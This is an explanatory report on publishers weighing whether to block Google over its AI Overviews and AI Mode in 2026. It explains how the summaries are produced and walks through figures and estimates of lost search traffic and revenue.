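# Publishers' reassessment of their relationship with Google over AI search summaries, 2026

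## What is the quarrel between publishers and Google about?

Since 2024 Google has placed short AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results, with links to the web pages they draw on. In 2025 it added AI Mode, a conversational search that answers with generated text and takes follow-up questions. Publishers of news, magazine and reference sites object to both. They argue that the AI answers use their work to satisfy readers who would once have clicked through to it, which takes away the visits that paid for the work. Google disputes this. By the summer of 2026, executives at several large publishers were publicly discussing whether to block Google from their sites.

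### The Wall Street Journal's report

That discussion reached a wide audience on 21 July 2026, when The Wall Street Journal published Alexandra Bruell's *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers*. Bruell named six companies that were reconsidering their dealings with Google: USA Today Co., Politico, The Economist, People Inc., Reuters and the forum Reddit. They had different steps in mind, and some were much closer to acting than others.

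Mike Reed, chief executive of USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), which publishes USA Today and a network of local newspapers, was willing to turn off Google's access if visits from search kept falling, according to the trade site PPC Land (2026). "It's time to take a stand and say enough is enough," he said. His company was already preparing for a future without revenue from Google traffic. Reed set no date, but on a call with investors on 6 August he guessed at nine, twelve or fifteen months (PPC Land, 2026). Adweek had reported a horizon of six to twelve months on 8 July, so the date had, if anything, moved later. His threat sounds at least as much like a bargaining position as a plan to leave. He told the investors that he would rather negotiate a licensing deal that kept his company's articles in both the ordinary results and the AI summaries, and that he would block Google first if a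 deal required it.

Neil Vogel, who runs People Inc., the owner of *People*, *Better Homes & Gardens* and *Travel + Leisure*, told the Journal that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table". He has less to lose than he once did, because Google supplied a quarter of his sites' traffic in early 2026, down from more than half two years earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that he had already complained at a conference in September 2025 that Google refused to pay publishers for their content while other large AI companies did pay.

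The others were more guarded. Reuters, which earns much of its revenue by selling news to other businesses, was considering a block only for its public news site. "We are certainly looking at the economic trade-offs between search and AI summaries," its president, Paul Bascobert, said. Politico employees had discussed limiting the access of Google and other bots to free articles, perhaps by making readers register and log in. The Economist had considered what would happen if it left, but Josh Muncke, its vice president of generative AI, said it was not discussing a complete exit. Reddit was in a different position because it had a contract under which Google paid to use its posts in AI training. That deal was about to end, and Reddit's executives were asking what they gained by continuing.

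Google answered that its AI search features "send billions of clicks to the web every week" and help publishers find an audience.

Reed, Vogel, Bascobert and Muncke all spoke on the record, while the Journal's reporting on Reddit and Politico came from unnamed sources. None of the companies had actually blocked Google. Digiday's *Threatening to quit Google’s crawlers is just publishers’ new hope* describes a lunch with an executive at a large publishing group who would have blocked Google the next day if the choice were personal, but who thought the risk to the company was too great. Digiday, which covers the media business, expected most publishers to reach the same conclusion.

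The Journal also has a stake in the quarrel, because it depends partly on search. Ten months earlier, Guaglione (2025) had interviewed the head of the Journal's search team about adapting to AI in *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’*.

### July, and what happened in October

The Journal's report dates from July 2026, though some accounts place it in late October. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌与出版商关系生变* (2026), a summary on the Chinese portal ifeng, appeared on the morning of 22 July, Beijing time. Quartz (2026) reported a 9% fall in Reddit's shares that Wednesday, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) followed on 23 July.

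PPC Land reports that on 22 July the Journal corrected its article's traffic estimates, which came from the measurement firm Semrush. Quartz, ifeng and TechSpot (2026) all repeated the original estimate that USA Today's national site had lost nearly half its American search visitors in a year. The corrected figure was 18%.

In mid-October, The New York Times and The Economist joined a coalition against the unpaid use of publishers' work in AI, according to a Reuters headline in White's *NYT and The Economist Join Publisher Coalition to Curb Unpaid AI Use* (2026). The Economist had ruled out leaving Google and joined an organised campaign instead. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported new figures from the analytics company Chartbeat. A week later, Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of Yahoo, spoke at a media industry meeting. *Yahoo CEO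 calls AI search an ‘existential issue’ for publishers* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported his view that AI answers were upsetting the long-standing exchange between publishers and search engines.

Emma Roth then reviewed two years of the dispute in a column for the technology site The Verge. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarised her column on 26 October. The summary also cites the Journal for traffic losses since 2022, which may be why the July report was given an October date. By 2 November, five organisations had taken a complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode to the European Commission, according to a headline in *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode* (White, 2026).

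### "Google Zero"

Much of this coverage uses the phrase "Google Zero" for the imagined point at which Google sends websites no visitors at all. Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, coined it in 2024. Javier (2026) explains in *Should we be worried about Google Zero?* that Patel was warning of the day when Google would make AI answers its default in place of links.

Javier thought that day had come, or that Google had at least announced it, in May 2026, when it presented a search page built around AI at its annual developer conference. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul* found that publishers were more resigned than shocked. In October, when shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell, commentators said that Google Zero had reached Google itself.

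The phrase overstates the situation in 2026. People Inc.'s remaining quarter is one counterexample, and USA Today Co.'s coverage of that summer's football World Cup is another. The coverage drew 97 million page views, and search drove nearly 65% of that traffic. Readers still go through Google to reach a news site when they want live events, and Kristin Roberts, who runs the company's media division, cited the tournament to investors to show this. The phrase describes a trend, and a planning assumption that some publishers have adopted.

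### Pages in exchange for clicks

Google Zero would end an arrangement that developed alongside web search. Google listed publishers' pages in its ordinary results without either side paying the other, and each side got something it could sell.

The quarrel starts with Googlebot, the crawler that feeds Google Search. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages, usually by following links from one page to the next. A site can ask a crawler to stay away through a text file named robots.txt, but for most of the past twenty years, according to PPC Land, a publisher that removed itself from Google would have hurt itself.

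Google processes what Googlebot collects and stores it in an index, which, like the index of a book, records which pages contain which words and cover which subjects. When somebody types a query, Google searches the index because searching the live web each time would take far too long. It ranks the matching pages and lists them, each with a title, a line or two of text and a link. These unpaid entries are called organic results. Advertisers pay for the advertisements that appear on the same screen.

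The reader then chooses a link and goes to the publisher's site. Referral traffic consists of visits that come through links on other services, and much of publishers' referral traffic has come from Google Search. Organic search traffic is the part that comes from unpaid search results. The Journal's disputed figures were estimates of this organic traffic.

The click-through rate is either the share of searches that end in a click on a link or the share of displayed results that are clicked. A rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used, because the two can give very different numbers. If a search returns ten links and the user follows one, the rate is 100% per search but 10% per result.

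Publishers make money when people visit their sites. Advertisers pay roughly in proportion to how many people see their ads, and a few visitors sign up for a newsletter or buy a subscription. Google benefits before the visit, because good pages in its index give people a reason to search, and people who search see the ads Google sells. Digiday describes the bargain as content for Google's results in exchange for traffic that publishers can turn into revenue.

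Newsrooms reorganised around this bargain and hired editors for search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting pages to rank well. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), these editors study Google's changing ranking system and write headlines and page descriptions that follow its guidelines while keeping to their publication's style. A publisher that has built part of its staff and habits around getting readers from Google has a hard time walking away, even if it has come to resent the company.

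### How a lost visit becomes lost revenue

In an invented example, an article appears in the results of 100,000 searches a month. At first, 5% of those searches lead to a click on the article, but this falls to 3% once an answer appears above the links. Each visitor views 1.5 pages on average, advertising brings in $20 per thousand page views, and one visitor in a thousand subscribes.

| In one month | Before | After |
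|---|---|---|
| Searches that show the article | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Click-through rate | 5% | 3% |
| Visits | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Page views | 7,500 | 4,500 |
| Advertising revenue | $150 | $90 |
| New subscribers | 5 | 3 |

The article's quality, its search ranking and public interest in its subject haven't changed, but the publisher loses $60 of advertising in the month, as well as two subscribers. At $10 a month each, a little less than USA Today Co. earns from a digital-only subscriber, those two would have brought in $240 over a year, four times the lost advertising. The article costs as much to report and edit as before, so nearly all of the loss comes out of profit.

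The result depends heavily on the subscription rate. If only one search visitor in ten thousand subscribes, the 2,000 lost visits cost about $24 a year in subscriptions, and the advertising loss is again larger. Reed told investors that much of his search traffic comes from people who read one thing and do not return. A publisher that sees its search visitors this way can contemplate losing them much more easily than one that finds its future subscribers through Google.

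The effect of Google's summaries is harder to isolate in a real company's accounts. USA Today Co. averaged 180 million unique visitors a month in the first quarter of 2026 and 158 million in the second, a fall that Roberts put down to fewer referrals from search. Second-quarter digital advertising revenue fell to $79.8 million from $87.9 million a year earlier. The chief financial officer, Trisha Gosser, named three causes of about equal size: changes in search, the loss of a partner in automated advertising sales, and a platform's policy change that hurt a supplier of sponsored links. A third of the $8.1 million decline is $2.7 million, or about half of one per cent of the company's revenue for the quarter. The search changes probably cost the company somewhat more than that, because growth in the advertising it sells directly hid part of the decline.

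The third quarter was worse. *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that digital advertising revenue fell 13.9% from the year before, even though the audience grew slightly from the spring, to 161 million visitors. The decline was concentrated in what the company calls indirect advertising, meaning automated sales and sponsored recommendations, which fell 32%. Gosser again cited lower page views from search and the lost partner, and this time attributed the third problem to Google's spam policy. The company lowered its revenue forecast for the year. Indirect advertising now makes up less than 5% of its business, which helps explain why Reed can talk about blocking Google, while an advertising-funded site with few subscribers would hesitate.

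### Where the summaries cut in

When Google shows an AI summary, Googlebot still fetches the publisher's page, Google still stores it in the index, and the summary may well link to it. But the reader has less need to follow the link.

Publishers might have accepted that if they could have kept their pages in the ordinary results but out of the summaries, but when the Journal's article appeared they generally could not. A setting called Google-Extended let a site stop Google from training its Gemini models on the site's pages. But Google used the same crawl for its search results and its AI answers, so a publisher that wanted the links had to let its pages be used in the summaries too. This is why Reed and Vogel spoke of leaving Google Search altogether, which is far more drastic than their complaint about AI would seem to call for. In June, Britain's competition regulator had ordered Google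 to separate the two uses, and Google promised to test the new control in Britain before offering it elsewhere.

Publishers' other grievance is payment. According to Digiday's account of the May redesign, they were becoming suppliers of information for Google's own search pages rather than destinations. Google conceded part of the point in a June policy paper, as Brooker (2026) reported in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*. By July it was paying more than 200 publishers for AI access to their content, while the rest still supplied it in return for clicks.

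## How do Google's AI summaries work?

To produce an AI summary, Google's search engine finds pages relevant to a question, and a language model from Google's Gemini family writes an answer based on them. A language model is a program that has learned to write from a vast amount of text. Google describes the main steps in its guides for website owners, but it leaves out much of what publishers would need to predict when Google will use their work.

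In an invented example, a reader types "why are egg prices going up", a question that several newspapers have covered that week.

### From the question to the answer

Google first decides whether to write a summary. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews appear only when the company expects them to be "additive to classic Search". Google must also have high confidence in the quality of the answer, according to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). It tries to avoid summaries on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous subjects, and for unusual searches where the web has little reliable material. Breaking news may not get a summary either, because the facts can change within minutes. The egg question would probably get one, since a good answer draws on several sources. Neither document gives a threshold for Google's confidence, so a newspaper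 can't predict which of its articles will appear beneath a summary.

The model then generates searches related to the question, and Google runs them at the same time, a step it calls query fan-out. Google's advice to site owners gives the example "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and weed prevention. The egg question might lead to searches about bird flu in laying hens, this month's wholesale prices and forecasts for the spring. Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, has said that a single request in AI Mode can lead to tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches, according to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026). Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, who works on search at Google, described AI Overviews as splitting questions and merging results in the same way.

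With fan-out, which publishers benefit depends less on what the reader typed. A farming magazine may supply part of the egg answer even though it would never have ranked for the reader's own words, while a newspaper with the top ordinary result may go unmentioned. Publishers can't safely respond by writing a page for every likely sub-question, because Google treats that as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate its results.

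For each search, Google's ranking systems fetch pages from its search index, and the model writes its answer from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It lets a summary include recent facts, such as last week's egg prices. It also means Google needs publishers' new reporting every day, not only when it trains a model.

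A page qualifies for Google's AI summaries if Google has indexed it and can show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the line or two of text under a link. The site must also have AI features switched on in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Google began testing that switch in June 2026, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

Outsiders disagree about how the retrieval works. In May 2025 the agency DEJAN published experiments suggesting that AI Mode uses FastSearch, a system revealed in American antitrust filings. FastSearch is faster than the full search engine but returns lower-quality results. Rijo writes that Google has not confirmed that AI Mode relies on it. If it does, a publisher's position in the ordinary results may count for less in AI Mode than Google's advice implies.

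Next, a customised Gemini model writes the answer, with help from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. According to Women in Tech SEO, expert testimony in the American antitrust case called the model behind AI Overviews MAGIT. When training the model for AI Mode, Google rewarded statements that were likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supported. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes".

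Google often changes the model behind its AI summaries. AI Mode began on Gemini 2.0 in March 2025 and moved to Gemini 2.5 that May, to Gemini 3 Flash in December and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. AI Overviews were running on Gemini 3 in April 2026 (Deda, *Google’s AI Overviews*, 2026). By August, people who tested AI Mode disagreed about which version most users were getting. In November, Google removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode screen (Schwartz, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, 2026). A publisher whose citations suddenly fall therefore has trouble telling whether the cause is a change to its own pages or to Google's model.

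Finally, Google adds links to the summary. It looks for additional supporting pages while the model is writing, so a summary may link to sites that an ordinary search would not have shown. For AI Mode, Google also trains the model to judge when a link would be useful, such as when the reader may want to book tickets. In a study of searches from March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 88% of summaries cited at least three sources and only 1% cited a single one. News sites accounted for 5% of links in both the summaries and ordinary results. Google's general guides only outline how it chooses links, but the company published a separate document on the subject in November 2026, as Schwartz reported in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026).

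### AI Overviews and AI Mode side by side

Google uses this process for both products, but they put the reader in different places.

| | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer appears | At the top of the ordinary results page | On a separate tab, which the reader can also reach from the search box |
| Which questions get one | Those where Google expects a summary to help | Far more, including long and complex ones |
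| Follow-up questions | Lead into AI Mode | Continue the same conversation |
| Where the links sit | In the text and on cards beside it | In the text of the answer |
| Ordinary results | Below the summary | None, unless Google returns links in place of an answer |

Readers can't turn AI Overviews off. They can select a "Web" filter to see only text links, but they have to do so after every search. People originally had to seek out AI Mode, but now they can enter it much more easily by continuing from an AI Overview.

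If the reader then asks, "when will they come down?", AI Mode carries over the context, so it takes "they" to mean egg prices and runs new searches. A few years ago the reader would have gone back to the results and perhaps opened a second article. AI Mode and AI Overviews may also use different models and techniques, so a newspaper cited in AI Overviews might not be cited in AI Mode for the same question.

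On an ordinary results page, other content often appears between the summary and the publisher's link. Staff at Truthout, a nonprofit news site, tried a number of searches after the May 2026 redesign. In most of them, the summary was followed by a heavy block of advertisements, then videos, short clips, trending posts and discussions (Owliaei, 2026, *Google’s New AI-Fueled Search Bar Threatens to Further Upend Journalism Industry*). Articles got a small fraction of the space. Truthout was making a case against Google and did not say how many searches it tried, but its description matches what others saw later that summer.

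Until late August, a long AI Overview usually opened only in part, with a "Show more" button. Google then began to open some of them at full length, according to WinFuture's *Google gegen Website-Betreiber* (2026). The answer filled the screen, with a box for further questions at the bottom, and pushed the ordinary results out of sight. Robby Stein, who runs Google's AI search products, confirmed the change and said that Google expands a summary only where it finds this most useful.

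### The rollout, 2024 to 2026

Google released AI Overviews to American users in May 2024, after a public trial. It introduced AI Mode on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States, and made it generally available there that May.

The biggest change to the page came on 19 May 2026, when Google replaced its search bar with a box that expands for long questions, suggests ways to phrase them and accepts images, files and browser tabs. According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, readers worldwide could now go straight from an AI Overview into a conversation with AI Mode, on computers and phones. VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box for the first time* described this as merging the two products into a single search flow. Google also announced "information agents", which monitor news sites and other sources in the background and send subscribers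 a written update when something changes. Readers who follow a story this way may not need to search for it.

AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July 2026, two years after the American launch, as Lellouche noted in *Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google launched both products there that day without consulting press publishers, according to Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026).

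On 15 October, Google promised clearer links and more context about sources (Budaraju, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, 2026). The update put more links in the text of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and brought rows of articles on developing stories to more countries and languages, according to *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026). A month later, Google removed the partial fade from the source cards beside AI Overviews, making them fully visible without a click (Schwartz, *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*, 2026).

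However, Peec AI, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers, found that the first link fell within the first third of an AI Overview in 76.8% of cases in September but only 51.8% in November, as Seyfferth reported in *Der erste Link in AI Overviews rutscht laut Peec AI weiter* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because Google can add links to an answer while starting them further down. But a reader who stops after the opening lines is now less likely to have seen a link.

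### How often the summaries appear

Google's guide for site owners states that AI Overviews "often don't trigger" but gives no percentage. The available figures come from outsiders, who count in different ways. Pew looked at searches people had made. Semrush, Ahrefs and Sistrix, which sell search data, check large collections of search terms to see which bring up a summary. Similarweb, another data company, reports searches with summaries as a share of all searches.

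| Study | Date | Share with an AI Overview | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | March 2025 | 18% | Searches in its study |
| Semrush | July 2025 | 24.6% | More than 10 million search terms |
| Ahrefs | November 2025 | 20.5% | 146 million results pages |
| Similarweb | July 2026 | 43% | All searches |
| Semrush | July 2026 | 48% | All searches |
| Sistrix | November 2026 | Over 80% | 1 million British search terms |

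The Sistrix figure, from Paine (2026), in *AI Overviews Climb. E-commerce Sites Now Exposed. (UK Data.)*, shows that Google now has a summary ready for most of the terms people in Britain search for. It doesn't show that four in five British searches bring up a summary, because it counts each term once, however many people search for it. If a million people type "facebook" to get to Facebook, that is a million searches but only one search term.

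Comparisons within one company's data are more reliable. In one year, Similarweb's figure nearly tripled from about 15%. Semrush found summaries on 6.5% of its terms in January 2025, according to SQ Magazine's *AI Overviews Statistics*. Eighteen months later, it found them on 48% of searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). In between, Semrush's figure peaked in July 2025 and then fell for a while.

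Erxleben's *Google Zero* (2026), a German article published on 24 August 2026, says that 43% of all Google searches now return AI answers. The figure almost certainly comes from Similarweb's 2026 report on generative AI, which Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026) had covered four weeks earlier. It probably describes the United States, because The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* gives Similarweb's estimate as nearly four in ten American searches. For Germany, Sistrix found in November that just over half of its search terms brought up a summary.

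All of these percentages leave out AI Mode, which gives a written answer to nearly every question. Google reported more than a billion monthly users for it in May 2026. Similarweb counted 279 million visits that month, up from 126 million the previous June. The two companies must be counting different things, since a billion users would make at least a billion visits, but both show rapid growth.

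It is less clear how often the summaries appear on news searches. Press Gazette's figure of nearly a quarter dates from May 2024, when AI Overviews had just launched. In November 2025 Ahrefs found news and shopping among the least affected subjects, according to Brandon Himpfen's *Google AI Overviews Appear on 21% of Desktop Search Queries*. A year later this had changed, at least in Britain. Paine writes that summaries had become common on news searches, and he measured the increase in the share of each site's search visibility that came with an AI Overview. Between 1 April and 9 November 2026 the share rose by 18 percentage points for The Sun, 23 for The Guardian, 25 for the Financial Times, 27 for The New York Times and 71 for The Observer. These figures cover everything a site ranks for, including old features and searches for the newspaper's own name, so they don't show how often summaries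 appear on searches for the day's news.

### Which searches lose the reason to click

The title and snippet of an ordinary search result show that a page explains egg prices, but readers have to open the page to get the explanation. An AI summary gives them the explanation directly. If it says that bird flu has killed laying hens and that new flocks take months to mature, most people who were merely curious don't need to click. The links are still useful to people who doubt the answer or want more detail, but that group is smaller. In one field experiment, clicks to outside sites fell by 39.8% on searches with an AI Overview, as Seyfferth reported in *AI Overviews kosten laut Feldversuch 40 Prozent der Klicks* (2026).

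An article's exposure therefore depends on how often Google shows a summary above it and how much of its value fits into a few sentences. Explainers are highly exposed on both counts. Ahrefs found that summaries appear mostly on long, informational searches and on questions, and most often on science and health topics. According to TechYes' *Google search ai update io 2026*, Stein told The Verge in May 2026 that a question in natural language would "reliably" bring up a summary. The egg article, which is typical of the work at risk, may have taken a reporter two days, but its main finding fits in one sentence.

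Breaking news has had more protection from AI summaries. Google has been cautious about summarising events while the facts are still changing, and AI Mode has been more likely to answer questions about current events with plain links. Readers following an election count or a football match also want continuing updates, which a single paragraph can't provide. This protection fades within a day or two, as people start asking why the event happened and the coverage turns into explainers, which are less protected.

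Recipes fall in between. Hundreds of sites publish nearly the same recipe for plain pancakes, and a summary can easily give the quantities and steps. A cook making croissants for the first time has more reason to visit a site, to see photographs of the dough at each stage and get advice from a writer who has already made the mistakes. Google is also narrowing that advantage by training AI Mode to use images and video for how-to questions.

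Product reviews used to be relatively safe from AI summaries because Google showed few of them on shopping searches. By October 2026, AI answers appeared on 88% of American searches by people close to a purchase, Semrush found (Seyfferth, 2026). The share also rose abruptly in Britain. For the outdoor retailer Go Outdoors, Paine measured it at 21.5% at the end of August and 87.4% ten weeks later.

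Google advises publishers to avoid what it calls commodity content, meaning material based on common knowledge that anyone could have written, such as an article titled "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers". It recommends first-hand reviews instead. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, made a similar distinction in November between sites that AI can easily replace and sites that it can't, as Schwartz reported in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (2026). This distinction probably predicts which pages people will still want to read in full, but an original review can lose readers too. After a magazine spends weeks testing vacuum cleaners, a reader may take the winner's name from the summary and go straight to a shop.

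## How much Google traffic have publishers lost?

Google Search sent publishers about 40% fewer readers in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to Chartbeat's annual playbook. This is the most recent large count and covers hundreds of publishers. Abu-Fadel reports that the fall was twice as steep as the previous year's, so the earlier fall was about 20%. Together, the two falls would leave publishers with about 48 visits from Google Search for every 100 they received in July 2024.

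Reported losses for individual publishers range from 1% to more than 85%. Some of these figures come from publishers' own records. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Chartbeat supplied one such count to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Two trade associations, the Association of Online Publishers (AOP) in Britain and Digital Content Next in the United States, gathered figures from their members. Semrush and Similarweb estimate visits without access to publishers' records.

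| Measured by | Period | Sample | What the figure covers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | July 2025 to July 2026 | Hundreds of publishers | Referrals from Google Search | −40% |
| Chartbeat | December 2024 to December 2025 | Its client network | Pageviews from Google Search | −34% |
| Chartbeat, for the Reuters Institute | November 2024 to November 2025 | More than 2,500 sites | Referrals from Google Search | −33% (US: −38%) |
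| AOP | First to second quarter of 2025 | Eight British publishing groups | Referrals from organic Google Search | −7.1% |
| Digital Content Next | May to June 2025 | 19 members | Referrals from Google | −1% to −25% |
| Semrush | June 2025 to June 2026 | USA Today | Estimated organic Google visits from US users | −18%, corrected from nearly half |
| Semrush | June 2025 to June 2026 | Politico, CNN, Business Insider | Estimated organic Google visits from US users | −23%, about −25%, over −85% |
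| Similarweb | Three years | The New York Times | Google's estimated share of all traffic | From 44% to 35.5% |

### Publishers' records and outside estimates

Chartbeat's clients install its software on their pages to record how each reader arrived. The resulting data is good evidence of what happened on those sites but weaker evidence about publishing as a whole, because Chartbeat's clients are the companies that choose to pay for analytics.

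The AOP's study has a similar limit. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes an analysis of 10.8 billion pageviews at eight large groups. The analysis left out rarely visited pages, which made up about a fifth of the traffic and may depend more on search than the rest. Reeves predicts that Google's traffic to these publishers will halve by the third quarter of 2027, assuming that the 7.1% fall between the first two quarters of 2025 repeats every quarter. One quarter's change can depend a lot on the season and the news, but his assumed rate of decline, about 25% a year, is still slower than the fall Chartbeat later recorded.

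Digital Content Next's members lost between 1% and 25% of their Google traffic over the same few weeks. The newsletter Stacked Marketer's *Does AI hurt search traffic… or not?* reports median falls of 10% overall, 7% for news brands and 14% for the others. These falls are presumably measured against the same weeks of 2024. With only 19 companies, two or three unusual members could move any of the medians.

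Semrush and Similarweb estimate traffic using samples of people's browsing and statistical models, without the publishers' records. They can cover almost any site, including those of companies that would never publish their own figures. But when two months are compared, an error in either estimate distorts the change between them. If the estimate is 20% too high for the first month and 20% too low for the second, a real fall of 18% looks like one of 45%.

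The Journal corrected its USA Today figure from nearly half to 18%, which shows how much such estimates can change. The figures for Politico, CNN and Business Insider may also be out of date, because they come from a summary that 凤凰网科技 published before the correction. Business Insider's 85% is the most striking figure in the debate and one of the least certain. That traffic fell is easier to believe than the size of the drop, because the Journal had already reported losses since 2022 at Business Insider, The Washington Post, HuffPost and the Journal itself, according to Abu-Fadel.

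### The month a count starts from

Google Search referrals to publishers fell 33% in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat's data for the Reuters Institute, but were only 21% below their May 2023 level. Referrals must therefore have been about 18% above that level in November 2024, the month of the American presidential election. In the United States, where the falls were 38% and 22%, they must have been about 26% above it. Part of the loss in the year to November 2025 therefore reversed an earlier rise.

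The 20% fall between July 2024 and July 2025 calls for more caution than the 40% fall over the following year. July 2024 was an exceptional month for news, with a British general election and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, so traffic would probably have dropped afterwards anyway. The 40% fall can't be explained in the same way, because July 2025 had no comparable event and July 2026 included the last weeks of the World Cup, which ought to have increased traffic.

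The latest fall was also faster than the industry had expected. Late in 2025, the Reuters Institute surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries. On average, they expected referrals from search engines to fall by 43% over the next three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Chartbeat then found a fall nearly as large over twelve months, although about four of those months had passed before the survey began.

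### What a falling share means

Similarweb's figure for The New York Times is a share of traffic, so it doesn't directly show how many visits the site lost. Suppose the site started with 100 visits, 44 from Google and 56 from elsewhere. If the other 56 visits stay level and now make up 64.5% of the total, the total must be 56 ÷ 0.645, or about 86.8. Google then supplies the remaining 30.8 visits, 30% fewer than before, even though its share fell by only 8.5 percentage points.

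The answer depends on the assumption about other traffic.

| Change in all other traffic | Change in Google visits |
|---|---|
| Up 43% | None |
| Up 10% | −23% |
| Level | −30% |
| Down 10% | −37% |

The Times has millions of subscribers, many of whom go straight to its site, so its other traffic may well have grown. For American news sites in general, a decline is more likely. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, use Similarweb estimates in which total American traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This comparison also starts from the election.

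Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports a milder decline among its clients, but it measures total pageviews. The weekly average across its network fell 5.9%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which Chartbeat regards as normal after a year of elections. Search traffic could have fallen much more than the total. If a site gets a fifth of its pageviews from search and loses a third of those, its total falls by about 7%.

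Other sources also offset some of the loss. Internal traffic, meaning pageviews that come from another page on the same site, was about 38% of the total on news and media sites in 2024 and about 41% from November 2025 onward. "Dark social", which covers links in emails, apps and private messages that leave no record of their origin, rose from 7% to 10% of traffic across the network. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that both were still growing in September 2026. All the chatbots together accounted for less than 1% of pageviews, although ChatGPT sent more than three times as many as a year earlier.

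A rise in internal traffic makes any figure given as a share of pageviews harder to interpret. When a reader arrives from Google and opens two more articles, Chartbeat counts one pageview as search and two as internal traffic. If a publisher gets its readers to open more articles per visit, search's share will therefore fall, even if Google sends as many people as before.

Chartbeat's quarterly reports have the widest geographical coverage, though the same caution applies. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, compared the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The last column below shows how much search pageviews would have changed if each region's total pageviews had stayed the same.

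| Region | Search share, Q3 2025 | Search share, Q3 2026 | Implied change in search pageviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 21% | 12% | −43% |
| Central Asia | 53% | 33% | −38% |
| Northern Europe | 19% | 13% | −32% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 27% | 19% | −30% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 17% | −29% |
| Middle East | 36% | 27% | −25% |
| Southern Europe | 33% | 25% | −24% |
| Southeast Asia | 43% | 35% | −19% |
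| Latin America | 27% | 23% | −15% |
| Africa | 41% | 46% | +12% |

Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share alone does not prove that search sent fewer pageviews. Chartbeat describes total traffic across its network as steady, which supports calculating the loss from search's share for the network as a whole, but not necessarily for each region. The North American result is close to the 40% loss that Chartbeat found by counting referrals.

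### Small sites and large ones

Chartbeat also split its clients by average daily pageviews. Search traffic fell by 60% at small sites (1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day), 47% at medium ones (10,000 to 100,000) and 22% at large ones (more than 100,000). Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) describes these as changes over two years, but Chartbeat labels them year-on-year in its own report. The two-year reading seems more likely, since the report covers data from January 2024. If the changes were year-on-year, small publishers were losing search readers much faster.

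Chartbeat's explanation is that large publishers have better-known names and more readers who come to them directly. That would protect their total traffic, but it explains less about why their search traffic held up better, unless many of their visitors search Google for the publication by name. Someone who types "BBC News" wants the site itself and has little use for a summary.

The gap between large and small sites is one reason that averages differ. In a hypothetical group, nine small sites each get 1,000 pageviews a day from search and one large site gets 91,000. If the small sites lose 60% and the large one 22%, the group's combined search traffic falls from 100,000 pageviews to 74,580, or by about 25%, but the median site loses 60%. The combined figure better reflects how many readers Google still sends, while the median better reflects a typical publisher's loss. Digital Content Next's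 figure is a median, while the AOP's is a combined total from groups so large that it can hide heavy losses at small titles.

Losses varied by subject as well as by publisher size. The Reuters Institute's report found that publishers of lifestyle and utility content, such as weather, TV guides and horoscopes, were more likely to have lost traffic. This fits Digital Content Next's finding that non-news brands lost twice as much as news brands.

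### Google Discover and the traffic that held up

Several figures that seem to contradict each other treat Google Discover differently. Discover is a feed in Google's phone apps and on Android phones that recommends articles without readers searching for anything. Its visits therefore come from Google but not from search results.

The 40% fall covers only Google Search. Chartbeat reported a separate decline for Discover, which was also steepening. The Reuters Institute also lists Discover separately, with traffic down 21% worldwide and 29% in the United States in the year to November 2025. Chartbeat's own report shows Discover down 16% in the year to December. The regional shares in that report probably combine Google Search and Discover, because Chartbeat treats them as the two main sources within "search".

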